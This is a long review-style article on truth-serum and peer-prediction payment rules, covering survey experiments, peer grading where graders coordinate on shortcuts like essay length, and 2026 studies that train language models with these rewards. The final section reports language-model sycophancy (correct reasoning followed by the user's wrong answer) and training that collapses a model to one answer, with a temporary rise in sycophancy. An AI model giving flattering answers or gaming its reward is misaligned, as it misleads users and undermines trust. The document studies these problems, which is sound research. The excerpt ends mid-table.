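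People have little reason to confess to something they haven't done, so the higher figures are probably closer to the truth. But the psychologists saw no scores while answering and earned nothing for themselves. John and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of asking for the truth from the effect of the incentive.

Lehmann adds that the announcement may not have been true. The truth serum makes honesty the best reply only if the other respondents are honest. The researchers evidently expected some to lie, since the survey also asked what share of the psychologists who had engaged in each practice would admit to it.

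### Does the payment matter, or only the announcement?

Lehmann calls this approach the "intimidation method" and points out that it could work just as well if the researchers never calculated a score. He compares it with the bogus pipeline, a technique in which psychologists connect people to a machine and tell them it detects lies.

In the last of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, 114 people voted on whether everyone in the study should donate $4 to an American arts agency. When the result was binding, 44% voted in favour. When it was hypothetical, 76% did. In the truth-serum version, where the vote was hypothetical but respondents were told that honesty would earn them more, 47% did. These respondents voted only once and saw no payments beforehand, so they couldn't have learned from the payments. The groups averaged fewer than 30 voters, though, so the true difference between the binding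 vote and the truth-serum vote could easily be 20 percentage points.

In a similar experiment by Barrage and Lee (2010), which Lehmann reviews, 40% voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one. The truth-serum announcement reduced the hypothetical figure only to 66%. Telling people in advance that hypothetical answers tend to be too generous worked equally well.

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) tested the method on larger groups in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. According to Lehmann, they asked people to toss coins and roll dice and report the results, with extra pay for heads and high numbers. Telling people that honesty would be rewarded reduced exaggeration. Showing some respondents their scores after each report had little further effect.

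The truth serum shouldn't work for coin tosses, because a person learns nothing about other people's tosses from her own. People who got heads should make the same forecast as people who got tails. If everybody is honest and forecasts 50% heads, both answers earn an information score of zero, and the extra pay makes lying profitable. If 60% claim heads and the average forecast is 55%, lying even raises the information score, since "heads" earns 0.09 and "tails" earns −0.12. The improvement in honesty is therefore good evidence that the announcement works, but very little evidence that the payment rule does.

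#### Learning from the payments

Some evidence suggests that the payments themselves can change answers. After every item in their second experiment, Weaver and Prelec showed the truth-serum groups what "recognise" and "don't recognise" each paid. Among participants who also earned a bonus for claiming items, false claims fell by about 18 percentage points over the 60 items. These participants earned 35 cents per item on average, whereas claiming everything would have earned them 8 cents. The announcement they had heard doesn't readily explain the decline, because it was the same throughout the survey. They may have doubted it at first and come to believe it when they saw the payments.

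In the third experiment, Weaver and Prelec dropped the announcement. They told 27 people only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants, and didn't ask for honesty or explain the scores. Again, false claims became less common as the survey went on. Over the whole survey, participants claimed 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% for the control group in the second experiment and 13% for the group that had heard the announcement. In the last quarter, they had the lowest rate of the three groups.

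This is the most direct evidence that truth-serum payments work without an announcement, but it is weak. The comparison groups came from an earlier experiment, and the difference from the control group in the last quarter was barely statistically significant. The test also appears to treat every answer as independent, although all the answers came from just 27 people.

The payments were also fixed in advance. Weaver and Prelec took them from the second experiment's truth-serum group, whose members had already heard that honesty pays and had mostly been honest. The new participants' answers therefore didn't affect one another's payments. They learned to respond to a list of payments that favoured honesty, which doesn't show that a group would reach the truthful equilibrium on its own.

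#### Separating the parts

In 2022, Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, tried to separate the truth serum's effect from those of the extra money and the forecasting task. They repeated an earlier study by Schoenegger, in which the truth serum had changed the answers to four of seven questions about topics such as torture and free choice. They randomly assigned 706 people from the UK to four groups:

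| Group | What the researchers said about the bonus | When respondents forecast others' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | £1 for the most truthful third | with each answer |
| Extra money | £1 for the third with the highest "quality" | after all the answers |
| Forecasts | no bonus | with each answer |
| Flat pay | no bonus | after all the answers |

The extra-money group's bonuses also went to the respondents with the highest information scores. In effect, this group received truth-serum payments without being told that honest answers would earn them more.

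Neither the truth-serum group's answers nor the extra-money group's differed significantly from the flat-pay group's on any of the seven questions, although one of the truth-serum group's differences barely missed the threshold. The truth-serum group did differ significantly from the extra-money group on two questions and from the forecasts group on one. But the test behind these results ignores chance variation in one of the two groups' answers. When Schoenegger and Verheyen used tests that allow for chance in both groups, they found no significant differences between any of the four groups.

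They call this a failure to replicate the earlier study but don't rule out small effects. The questions may also have been a poor test of honesty, because people have little reason to hide their views on determinism in an anonymous survey. There is no correct answer to compare their responses with, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown which group was more honest.

Lehmann describes a similar result by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2022). Their announcement and payments made no difference to people's answers about their health, well-being and language skills. But when the researchers preselected an answer, the truth-serum group was slightly less likely to keep it. The announcement seems to matter most when people have a reason to answer inaccurately, such as a bonus, embarrassment or the wish to finish quickly.

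### How strong is the evidence?

Lehmann concludes from his review that evidence for these payment rules' effect on truth-telling is limited and generally weak, and he doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. He thinks the announcement slightly but reliably improves accuracy. But most studies that claim to test the Bayesian truth serum test only the announcement, and he makes an exception only for Weaver and Prelec's second and third experiments.

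Cvitanić and colleagues, who include Prelec, are more positive. They write that the truth serum has been applied successfully in several fields, and cite Howie and colleagues' study of new pharmaceutical products. But Lehmann explains that the doctors in that study had no incentive to be honest. The researchers used the truth serum afterwards to combine the doctors' forecasts, so the study didn't test whether payments make people more truthful.

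Lehmann also objects to the common practice of paying a fixed bonus to the highest scorers, as in Weaver and Prelec's first experiment and in Schoenegger and Verheyen's. A truth serum makes honesty the best way to raise one's *average* score, but not necessarily the best way to finish among the highest scorers. A respondent whose honest answers would earn a middling score may have a better chance of winning the bonus by giving an answer that usually scores badly but occasionally scores very well.

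Some researchers test a payment rule by applying it to old forecasts and checking whether accurate forecasters receive high scores. This can show that the rule pays honest people fairly, but Lehmann does not consider it evidence that the rule would make people answer truthfully, because the forecasters were answering under different incentives.

He argues that a truth serum should be compared with simply asking people, which is what most researchers do now. It has to produce better answers than a flat fee does, by enough to justify the extra cost and effort, but it needn't do as well as paying for verified answers. For many ordinary questions, people paid a flat fee already seem honest enough.

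#### Is the announcement true?

Researchers who tell respondents that honesty pays best should have reason to believe it. Under a truth serum, whether honesty pays best depends on other respondents being honest and on respondents forming their beliefs roughly as the theory assumes. Lehmann warns that respondents who discover that the claim was false may stop trusting researchers' instructions.

Researchers can check afterwards whether honest answers did score higher, as respondents were told. In the truth-serum group of Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, claiming to recognise an invented item lowered a respondent's score for 21 of the 24 such items, so what the group was told was largely right. Roth and Rigol's field experiment, described earlier, supports the same conclusion.

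Lehmann gives a less reassuring example from a survey of energy experts by Zhou and colleagues (2019). Experts who predicted that oil prices in Australia would rise by 11–25%, or by 51% or more, earned high scores, while those who predicted 26–50% earned a negative score. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the truth serum's assumptions didn't hold. A low score would be difficult to explain to an expert who had been told that honest answers score best, though it doesn't prove that the expert would have expected to gain by lying.

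### Would simpler rules work better?

Lehmann blames much of the weak evidence on the complexity of the payment rules. Theorists have kept improving the rules' properties, but the newer rules tend to be harder to explain. Respondents who don't understand how their answers affect their pay can't respond to the incentive, so an experiment with them can't test it. Lehmann therefore wants rules that researchers can explain in full.

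One of his examples is the bet on how many people will pick each answer, which Baillon, Peker and van der Zee used with boxes of coloured balls. They explained the payments in full but gave no hint that honesty was the best strategy, so participants' extra effort must have come from the payments and not from being told that honesty was best.

Karger and colleagues (2021) tested another rule that is easy to explain. They gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks and told one group that they would earn more the closer they came to the predictions of a team of highly skilled forecasters. This group was more accurate than people on a flat fee, and almost as accurate as people paid according to the true outcomes. But the skilled forecasters were a separate team paid according to the outcomes, so the participants couldn't earn more by agreeing on a false answer.

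Lehmann cites a study of frequency-weighted payments in which Timko and colleagues (2023) explained the basic features of the Peer Truth Serum to one group of online workers and tested their comprehension. The quality of these workers' answers about themselves improved slightly but significantly. Lehmann doubts that passing the test meant the workers understood the payment rule, so this study doesn't fully separate the effect of the payment from the effect of what workers were told about it either.

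*Choice-matching*, which Cvitanić and three colleagues proposed in 2019, adds a second question that the centre can score. Each respondent's pay depends partly on her own score on that question and partly on the average score of the people who gave the same answer to the first question as she did. If she expects people who share her opinion to score higher on the second question than people who don't, she does best to state that opinion honestly.

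Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) used a version of choice-matching in Warsaw to ask how much residents would pay for new solar panels. They also asked how much of a 1,000-zloty budget each person would give to reforestation. The method relies on a consistent link between the two answers, but only 54% of respondents thought that support for one went with support for the other, and 25% thought the opposite. Choice-matching raised the amount people said they would pay for the panels. The researchers couldn't observe what people would have paid, so the higher amounts might have been either more accurate or exaggerated. Respondents also reported understanding the survey less well with choice-matching.

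Explaining the payments can make people less honest. *Belief Elicitation*, by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, studied a scoring rule for probabilities that is popular among economists. Participants were asked to report a probability that the researchers already knew. When they had clear information about the incentives, more than 40% of the reports were false, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth. A truth serum should be even harder to understand than this rule, because its payments also depend on other people's answers.

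Weaver and Prelec defend the short announcement partly for this reason. They think details of the formula might confuse respondents or encourage them to game it. Their third experiment also suggests that people don't always need an explanation, because they can learn from repeated payments. But this learning requires a long survey with many similar questions, and the people who answer early benefit little from it.

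To help settle the matter, Lehmann suggests that researchers give two groups different but equally correct explanations of the same rule. If the groups behaved differently, the explanation itself would be having an effect.

### Little chance to coordinate

These studies are much better tests of incentives than of collusion. Most respondents were strangers who took a survey once, couldn't see one another's answers and didn't know the formula. Even someone who wanted to cheat would have had trouble working out which false answer to give, let alone getting others to give it. Many of the candy players settled on one answer and these respondents didn't, but that doesn't show that a truth serum prevents people from doing so.

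Weaver and Prelec's data do show how much the payments depend on what other people do. They calculated what the truth serum would have paid each group in the first experiment, including the groups that knew nothing about it:

| Information score for an invented item | "Recognise" | "Don't recognise" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | −0.99 | +0.34 |
| Control with bonus | +0.23 | +0.08 |

In the control group with the bonus, people exaggerated so much that false claims were *surprisingly* common, so the formula would have rewarded them. Weaver and Prelec saw the same pattern in their other experiments with similar incentives. They suggest that the people who exaggerated didn't think of themselves as doing so, and therefore underestimated how much others would.

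If the third experiment had based payments on that control group's answers, participants would have seen that claiming to know invented items paid slightly better than admitting ignorance. They might then have learned to exaggerate, without any collusion. So besides persuading individuals, the announcement may make the payments favour honesty for later participants, by making most of the early answers honest.

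To save respondents work, Weaver and Prelec suggest collecting forecasts from a small random sample, calculating provisional scores, and asking everyone else only for an answer. The centre could then pay people immediately. But if it also showed what each answer paid, as in the second experiment, early respondents could tell later ones which answer to choose. Crowd workers could do this in online forums without understanding the truth serum.

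Lehmann proposes testing resistance to collusion directly by giving groups a question, access to the payment rule and a chance to agree on their answers. If agreeing on a false answer were hard enough, the groups might find it easier to earn a high reward by answering honestly.

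## Peer grading: learning, borderline cases and shortcuts

In peer grading, students mark one another's work, so an online course with tens of thousands of students can set essays and programming exercises that its staff couldn't mark alone. Most courses don't score the graders, and students often hand in minimal feedback without much thought, according to *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* (Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, 2016). Peer prediction could reward careful grading. But students grade repeatedly, so they can learn from earlier rewards, unlike most of the survey respondents described above.

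### A classroom experiment

Radanovic and colleagues tested the Peer Truth Serum for Crowdsourcing, which divides the reward for a match by the answer's frequency in the batch. Students in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL in Lausanne took three quizzes in which they completed or corrected code. They then graded other students' answers, with access to the official solutions, for bonus points towards their own grades. The researchers split the students into three groups and changed each group's bonus scheme from quiz to quiz. A grade counted as wrong if it differed from the teaching assistants' grade.

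After the first two quizzes, each student graded four partial solutions, and the schemes made no significant difference. After the third, each student graded ten:

| Bonus scheme | Students | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Peer Truth Serum for Crowdsourcing | 16 | 6.9% |
| Flat agreement | 16 | 10.5% |
| Fixed bonus | 14 | 12.0% |

The first group made significantly fewer errors than either of the others, though the difference from the fixed-bonus group was barely significant (p = 0.0497). This evidence is encouraging but weak, because each scheme in the third quiz applied to a single group of about 15 students, and one group may have contained better graders. The researchers had also increased the workload after finding no effect twice.

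Some similar evidence comes from paid crowd workers. Shnayder and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Faltings, Pu and Tran in which simple payment rules encouraged effort and workers didn't seem to coordinate on a fixed answer. They suggest that coordination was harder because the task had many possible answers.

### Learning what pays

To study what happens over many rounds, Shnayder and colleagues use *replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary biology. Each grader follows a strategy, such as honesty or always saying "high", and sometimes switches to one that pays more. Suppose a share x of graders use a strategy that pays U on average, and the average payment across all graders is A. The share then changes at the rate

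x(U − A),

so strategies that pay more than average spread and the others shrink. The *basin of attraction* of honesty is the set of starting mixtures from which everyone ends up honest. If it is large, honesty can survive a lot of early lying.

In one of their examples, half the submissions are good and half are weak. Graders recognise a good one 90% of the time and a weak one 80%. Two honest graders therefore agree 75% of the time, and an honest grader agrees with someone who always says "high" 55% of the time.

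Suppose the course pays for flat agreement, 60% of graders are honest and the rest always say "high". An honest grader matches her peer with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.67. A grader who always says "high" matches with probability 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.73, so honesty dies out. Honesty spreads to all graders only if more than 69% start out honest.

Miller and colleagues' method has the same weakness. In another example, where most graders see "high" whatever the quality, both fixed answers attract the population much more strongly than honesty does.

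Jurca and Faltings's payments for groups of four remove the unanimous equilibria, but the population can still settle just short of unanimity. Under the four-diner payments described earlier, if everyone ignores the meal and about 3% say "liked", both answers pay about 93 cents. If fewer people say "liked", it pays more than the other answer, and if more do, it pays less, so the share returns to about 3%.

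Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts the matches expected by chance, fixed answers always earn zero on average. In the example with good and weak submissions, if a match is worth a dollar, an honest grader earns 24.5 cents times the share of other graders who are honest. Honest grading therefore spreads to all graders from any starting mixture that includes some honest ones.

Shnayder and colleagues also studied a logarithmic version of the Peer Truth Serum. It divides an answer's share among the graders of one submission by its share among all graders, and the reward is the logarithm of that ratio. This works well if a very large number of people grade each submission. With few graders, the first share varies by chance, and the average logarithm of a varying number is lower than the logarithm of its average. This lowers the average reward for honest graders, but not for graders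 who all give the same answer, because their share is always 100%. Even 16 peers per submission weren't enough to remove the problem, and online courses typically use three to five.

#### Simulations based on real courses

Shnayder and colleagues then fitted their model to 325,523 peer assessments of 104 questions from 17 online courses. Most questions had three or four possible grades. For each question and payment rule, they started from 100 random mixtures of strategies and counted how often the population became honest. The strategies included giving a fixed grade, grading one step too high or too low, and merging neighbouring grades.

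Correlated agreement, which also rewards different answers if they are positively correlated, did best among the rules suited to small groups of graders. Extending Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule directly to more than two grades gave very uneven results. On many questions, neighbouring grades were positively correlated, so graders could gain by reporting them as the same grade, like the diners who called spoiled meals bland.

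The simulations treated the grades that students had actually given as honest. Shnayder and colleagues accept this for lack of better data, but some of those grades came from students who had hardly looked at the work. Shnayder and colleagues also subtracted a tiny amount from the payment for strategies that use the signal dishonestly, so that ties went to honesty. This helps correlated agreement in particular, because under that mechanism merging two grades often pays exactly as much as honesty.

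A more important omission is the effort that careful grading takes. Suppose a course using Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule scales its rewards so that a careful grader earns twice the value of her effort when everyone else is careful. If fewer than half of the others are careful, she earns less than her effort is worth and would do better to give a fixed grade. Graders therefore no longer end up honest from every starting point.

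#### When individual graders learn

Replicator dynamics describe a large population. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) instead follows two graders through a long series of tasks, each with two possible answers. A common assumption is that such learners have *no regret*, which means that in the long run a grader earns at least as much per task as she would have by following any single strategy throughout, given what the other grader reported.

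Feng and colleagues prove that this isn't enough to guarantee honesty under any payment rule that uses a fixed number of recent tasks, because two graders can agree on a sequence of answers in advance. Their paper studies a version of correlated agreement that pays a grader a dollar for matching the peer on the current task and takes away a dollar for matching the peer's previous answer. If both graders alternate "high" and "low" without reading anything, as in the earlier example with the determinant rule, they earn the full dollar nearly every time. No other strategy could have earned them more, so they have no regret.

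Honesty does win if the graders learn more mechanically. Suppose each grader keeps a running total of what she would have earned from each of four strategies: honesty, swapping the two answers, always saying "high" and always saying "low". She is more likely to choose a strategy with a higher total, and almost certain to choose one that is far ahead. Feng and colleagues prove that two such graders end up either both honest or both swapping if their signals are positively correlated.

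Strategies that give the same answer every time can't build up a large total. Always saying "high", for example, gains a dollar whenever the peer says "high" and loses it on the next task, so its total stays within a dollar of zero. The totals for honesty and swapping add up to zero, so when one falls, the other rises. If one grader is honest and the other swaps, both lose money on average, and eventually one of them changes strategy. Once both use the same strategy, that strategy earns more and they choose it more often.

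Several standard learning algorithms work this way, and all the ones Feng and colleagues simulated converged. But the graders must see each other's past answers to work out what each strategy would have earned. The proof also applies only when there are two possible answers, and it leaves out effort. The candy players, who were free to learn however they liked, often learned to give the same answer every time.

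### Essays near the borderline

So far, we have assumed that a grader who can report "high" or "low" also receives one of two signals. But a grader who reads an essay forms a much finer impression of it. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models this impression as a number. The teacher announces a threshold and asks graders to report "high" if their impression is above it.

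In the main example, a grader's impression is the essay's quality plus her own error. Quality and error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the teacher sets the threshold at 1, about 24% of impressions count as "high".

A grader whose impression is exactly 1 knows that part of it is probably her own error, so her best estimate of the essay's quality is 0.5. She expects her peer's impression to be around 0.5 too, and thinks there is a 34% chance that it is above 1.

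Under flat agreement, she does better by saying "low", gaining 32 cents if a match pays a dollar. If everyone else uses the threshold of 1, all graders with impressions below 2 do best to say "low". As some of them switch, "high" becomes even rarer, and graders with still better impressions want to say "low" as well. The threshold keeps rising until everyone says "low".

A small error starts this drift. In a numerical illustration by Frongillo and colleagues, a threshold of 0.1 moves to 0.13 and then to 0.16. A threshold below zero drifts the other way, until everyone says "high". The only informative equilibrium is a threshold of exactly zero. In the earlier simulations, honesty under flat agreement survived if enough graders started out honest, but here any deviation from zero grows.

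Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule moves the threshold in the opposite direction. It compares the grader's 34% with the 24% of all reports that are "high", so she does best to say "high", as does a grader whose impression is slightly below 1. If everyone else uses the teacher's threshold, the best threshold for a single grader is 0.27. The threshold therefore falls until it reaches zero, where half the reports are "high", and it returns to zero after any small departure.

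This rule keeps the reports informative, but the teacher can't choose what they mean. She wanted them to single out roughly the best quarter of the essays, but they end up singling out the better half. Frongillo and colleagues find the same stable threshold for the robust Bayesian truth serum and the determinant rule.

The problem also affects frequency-weighted payment. If the centre calculates the frequencies from the batch, a grader with two possible answers makes the same comparison as under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, so the threshold again falls to zero. If the centre fixes the frequency of "high" at 34%, a threshold of 1 is an equilibrium, because the grader at the borderline is indifferent. But this equilibrium is unstable, because if graders become slightly stricter, a borderline grader's estimate falls below 34%, so she says "low" and the threshold keeps rising.

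The results depend on how quality is distributed. If the essays fall into two clearly separate groups and graders make small errors, a threshold between the groups is stable even under flat agreement. Few graders are then close to the borderline, and the situation resembles the usual model with two signals. With three groups, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule has two stable thresholds, one in each gap. But a teacher usually doesn't know the distribution of impressions and can't change it.

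Frongillo and colleagues propose offering graders more grades than the teacher needs and combining them afterwards. In the example, she could offer four grades and use a form of correlated agreement that also rewards adjacent grades. The stable thresholds are then about −0.73, 0 and 0.73. If she counts only the top grade as "high", about 30% of grades qualify, much closer to the quarter she wanted. She still can't choose the thresholds freely. Rewarding only exact matches wouldn't work here, because with errors this large the extra thresholds would return to zero.

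These theoretical and numerical results assume that graders notice small differences in expected payment. With the threshold at 0.1, a grader whose impression is 0.11 gains only about three cents per dollar by misreporting. Drift may therefore be slow near the middle of the scale, but the incentive to misreport is much stronger when a teacher wants an unusually high or low standard.

### Grading by length

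Careful grading takes time, but students can see some features of an essay without reading it. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) examine what happens when graders use such a feature to coordinate. In their model, observing the feature takes no effort.

Suppose half the essays are long, and length has nothing to do with quality. If all graders say "high" for long essays and "low" for short ones, they always agree. They also use both answers equally often, so it doesn't look as if they are giving a fixed answer. With the graders from the earlier example, who recognise 90% of good work and 80% of weak work, the average payments are:

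| Rule | Everyone grades carefully | Everyone grades by length |
|---|---|---|
| Flat agreement | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh | 0.245 | 0.50 |
| Peer Truth Serum for Crowdsourcing | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Square-root agreement | 1.22 | 1.41 |

Under every rule, grading by length pays more than reading the essays, even before counting the effort it saves. It is also an equilibrium, because if everyone else grades by length, a grader who reads the essays matches them only by chance. The multi-task rules prevent graders from gaining by repeating one answer, but they don't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about something else.

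Gao and colleagues prove that no payment rule can avoid this if the centre has only the graders' reports and doesn't know the probabilities of the signals. The reasoning is the same as in the earlier argument about two cities. If an easily checked feature follows the same statistical pattern across graders as their careful judgements do, the centre must pay the same for both, and grading by the feature takes less effort.

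Radanovic and colleagues give a different example of free information affecting payments, in a simulation that applied the Peer Truth Serum for Crowdsourcing to air quality data from 116 places in Strasbourg. Sensors that reported honestly averaged 6.8 points, compared with 2.3 if all sensors merged the four pollution levels into two and zero if they all reported "low". A sensor that reported at random usually earned close to zero or less. But random reports from one fixed location averaged 26.8 points, because pollution there differed persistently from the rest of the city. When the sensors moved to random locations every hour, the highest average for random reports fell to 3.7.

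### Checking some of the essays

In a course, the teacher or an assistant can always grade a few essays. Gao and colleagues compare two ways of using these trusted grades. In both, the centre checks each essay with some probability and pays the grader according to how well she agrees with the trusted grade. For unchecked essays, one method uses peer prediction and the other pays everyone a flat amount.

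Gao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, peer prediction increases the number of checks needed, even though it also uses the other graders' reports. To see why, suppose a match is worth a dollar, reading an essay takes five cents' worth of effort, and the assistant is as accurate as the students. The centre scores checked essays with Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, using the assistant's grades in place of a peer's. On these essays, a careful grader averages 24.5 cents and one who grades by length averages zero.

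With flat pay on the other essays, a grader benefits from grading carefully only when the centre checks her. If it checks 20% of essays, she gains 0.2 × 24.5 = 4.9 cents per essay on average, which almost covers her effort. If it checks more than 20.4%, careful grading is best for her, whatever the other students do.

Now suppose the centre uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule on the unchecked essays too. If everyone grades carefully, each grader keeps 24.5 − 5 = 19.5 cents per essay. If everyone grades by length, each earns 50 cents per unchecked essay. The centre has to check more than 61% of essays for careful grading to pay better. To make a single grader abandon length while everyone else still uses it, the centre would have to check 74%.

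Larger payments widen the gap. If the centre doubles all the payments, flat pay requires checks on only about 10% of essays. Peer prediction still requires checks on at least 51%, even with very large payments, because larger payments also make grading by length more profitable.

The proof requires the shortcut to be an equilibrium and to pay more than honest grading when nobody checks, even if careful grading takes no effort. Gao and colleagues show that this holds for all the peer-prediction rules they know of that work without knowing the signal probabilities, if the shortcut produces each possible answer equally often. For rules that ask for forecasts, they also assume a symmetric scoring rule. The requirement can fail for other shortcuts. If 95% of essays are long, grading by length earns only 9.5 cents under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which is less than careful grading earns even without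 checks. But students could choose a stricter definition of "long" that splits the essays evenly.

#### How far does the result go?

The comparison holds peer prediction to a demanding standard, that honesty must pay better than the shortcut. If the centre only wants honesty to be an equilibrium, it needs no checks in this example, because a student who expects the others to be careful earns 24.5 cents for five cents of effort. Flat pay with checks gives a stronger guarantee, since it doesn't depend on what she expects from the others.

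Gao and colleagues also assume that rewards are free, which is reasonable for course credit but not for money. They report that a grading system with checks and flat rewards worked well over three years in a large class. They suggest that future work make the chance of a check depend on the reports. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) takes up this idea.

Another possibility, proposed by de Alfaro and colleagues, is to arrange the students in layers. The teacher checks the top layer, and peer prediction links each layer to the one above it. The checks give students in the top layer a reason to be honest, which gives those in the next layer a reason too, and so on down. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, but Gao and colleagues point out that every student must know which layer she is in.

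Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, say that their results refute or at least qualify the claim in Gao and colleagues' subtitle that "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse". They rate each peer-prediction rule by the share of tasks the centre would have to check to motivate graders as well as the rule does. In their model, graders can choose any level of effort, not just all or nothing. Payments can't be negative, so the centre can't make a few checks effective by threatening large fines.

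The key quantity in their model is how much a little extra effort raises a grader's score, relative to the random variation in that score. Scores based on checking only a few essays vary a lot by chance. In a simple example where two graders compete for a prize, the prize may have to be 41% larger if the scoring adds as much random variation as there already is in the quality of the grading. Xu and colleagues cite earlier simulations by Zhang and Schoenebeck in which peer prediction responded to effort about as well as checking 20% of tasks, provided graders were already working fairly hard.

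This is a good reason to use peer prediction in a class where most students already grade carefully, but it doesn't solve the problem with length. In Xu and colleagues' model, graders who make less effort grade less accurately, but they still report what they saw, make their errors independently, and have no shared feature to coordinate on.

If the rewards count towards students' own grades, they should also be fair to each student. In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) examined how closely graders' rewards matched the quality of their grading. Most standard peer-prediction rules did poorly in their peer-assessment experiments, even though the experiments didn't include easily checked features that graders could coordinate on.

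## Language models as respondents

Developers can train a language model on the peer-prediction reward, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely in future. Unlike a student or survey respondent, the model doesn't have to work out, or be told, which answers earn more. The graders in the replicator model similarly drifted towards whatever strategy earned more. Two studies from 2026 train models this way without using any correct answers.

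### Sixty-four answers to one question

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to favour instead of the one its knowledge best supports. Training can make sycophancy worse, because developers often train models on human ratings and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

Mytsyk and colleagues prepared 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of the user's opinion. One question asks whether Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, and the user claims to come from Erdenet and says Erdenet is the capital. They print three responses in which the model reasons correctly that the capital is Ulaanbaatar but then answers "false".

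For each training question, the model produces 64 responses, each with an answer and a forecast of the percentage of people who would say "true". The training program treats the responses as a crowd of respondents and calculates their truth-serum scores, giving the information score and the prediction score equal weight. It then subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

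The researchers asked 100 new test questions, each with and without a statement of the user's opinion. The main model, SmolLM3-3B, changed its answer on 23% of questions before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy when the user stated an opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Without the statement, its accuracy fell by two percentage points, which could be chance.

Using the same training method to reward correct answers instead produced similar results, with 5% of answers changing. But simply training the model on correct answers to questions with made-up user opinions did slightly better than either, reducing changes to 1% with about an eightieth of the computing. Mytsyk and colleagues therefore recommend the truth serum only where correct answers are scarce and computing is plentiful.

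### What the theorems cover

In the theory behind this method, each response has a signal, drawn at random from the answers the model would give if it ignored the user's opinion. All 64 responses come from the same model and the same prompt, so Mytsyk and colleagues argue that they automatically share a prior. Each response either reports its signal or, with a fixed probability, repeats the user's view. They prove three results:

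1. A response maximises its expected reward by forecasting the group's answers as accurately as its signal allows, whichever answer it gives. This holds for any group size because the two scores have equal weight. If some of the group repeat the user's view, the best forecast takes them into account.
2. If the forecasts are of this kind and the group is large enough, repeating the user's view earns less on average than reporting the signal. This is true whether the other responses are all honest or only some are.
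3. In a very large group, no shared rule for turning signals into answers earns a higher information score than honesty, as Prelec had claimed for human respondents.

The second result holds on average over many questions but can fail on a single one. Suppose forecasts are close to 50%, but 90% of the signals on some question agree with the user. Repeating the user's view then earns an information score of 0.59, while reporting the signal earns 0.37 on average. If only 10% of the signals agree with the user, repeating the user's view earns −1.61, while reporting the signal still earns 0.37 on average. If the two kinds of question are equally common, honest reporting earns much more overall. Repeating the user's view earns more only where the model already tends to agree with the user, so rewarding it there does little harm.

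None of this proves that training reduces sycophancy. The theorems compare rewards while the rest of the group's behaviour stays fixed, but training changes all the responses together. The forecasts may also be wrong at first. If 80% of responses repeat the user's view and the typical forecast for that answer is 50%, repeating it earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 and the other answer earns −0.92. Training then makes the model more sycophantic until the forecasts match how often each answer is given. Mytsyk and colleagues predicted this temporary rise and saw it in four of their five truth-serum runs with the main model, though they ran each version only once and can't rule out chance.

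### When the model gives only one answer

In one run, Mytsyk and colleagues removed the prediction score, so nothing rewarded accurate forecasts. If forecasts stay at 50%, the more common answer's advantage grows with its share of responses. It scores 0.41 more than the other answer when 60% of responses give it, and 2.20 more when 90% do.

The model ended up giving the same answer to every question, like diners who all say "liked", and its accuracy fell to about 50% on validation questions that were half true and half false. The result also shows that the main measure, the share of answers that changed under pressure, can be misleading. With the training prompt, that share fell by 24 percentage points, because a model that always gives the same answer never changes it. But it rose by 24 points with an ordinary prompt that didn't ask for a forecast.

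When all 64 responses give the same answer and forecast 100% for it, each gets a reward of zero, as the unanimous diners did under the truth serum. Subtracting the group's average reward still leaves zero for every response, so training does not push the model away from unanimity.

To escape, the model would first have to produce a different answer by chance, and training might then discourage that answer. A single dissenting answer makes up 1.6% of a group of 64. If the typical forecast for that answer was 1%, it is surprisingly common and scores 0.45, but if the forecast was 5%, it scores −1.16.

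Making honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward wouldn't help with this kind of training, because the model learns only from differences in reward within a group. Even if a rule rewarded a unanimous group much less than an honest one, subtracting each group's average would remove that difference.

The prediction score doesn't always prevent the collapse. Another model, Phi-3-mini, received the full truth-serum reward and also began giving the same answer whether or not the user had stated an opinion. Mytsyk and colleagues reported results from an earlier version of that model, which they chose by hand after checking its accuracy, so this run did require the correct answers.

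They were also surprised that the prediction score alone reduced answer changes by 14 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and 21 with the training prompt, even though it doesn't directly reward any particular answer. They suggest two explanations but test neither. The training prompt told the model that surprisingly common answers would earn more, which may have influenced it even though this was no longer true. Alternatively, responses that gave the majority answer may also have contained better forecasts, so rewarding the forecasts reinforced that answer.

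### Which payment rules worked?

Mytsyk and colleagues repeated the training with three other rules. One was the Peer Truth Serum, which pays more for matching a peer on a rarer answer. For each question, it took the frequencies from answers the model had already given, so the model didn't have to make forecasts. The others were Witkowski and Parkes's robust truth serum and its variant with a fixed total payment. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

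| Payment rule | Answers changed, ordinary prompt | Answers changed, forecasting prompt | Accuracy under pressure, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
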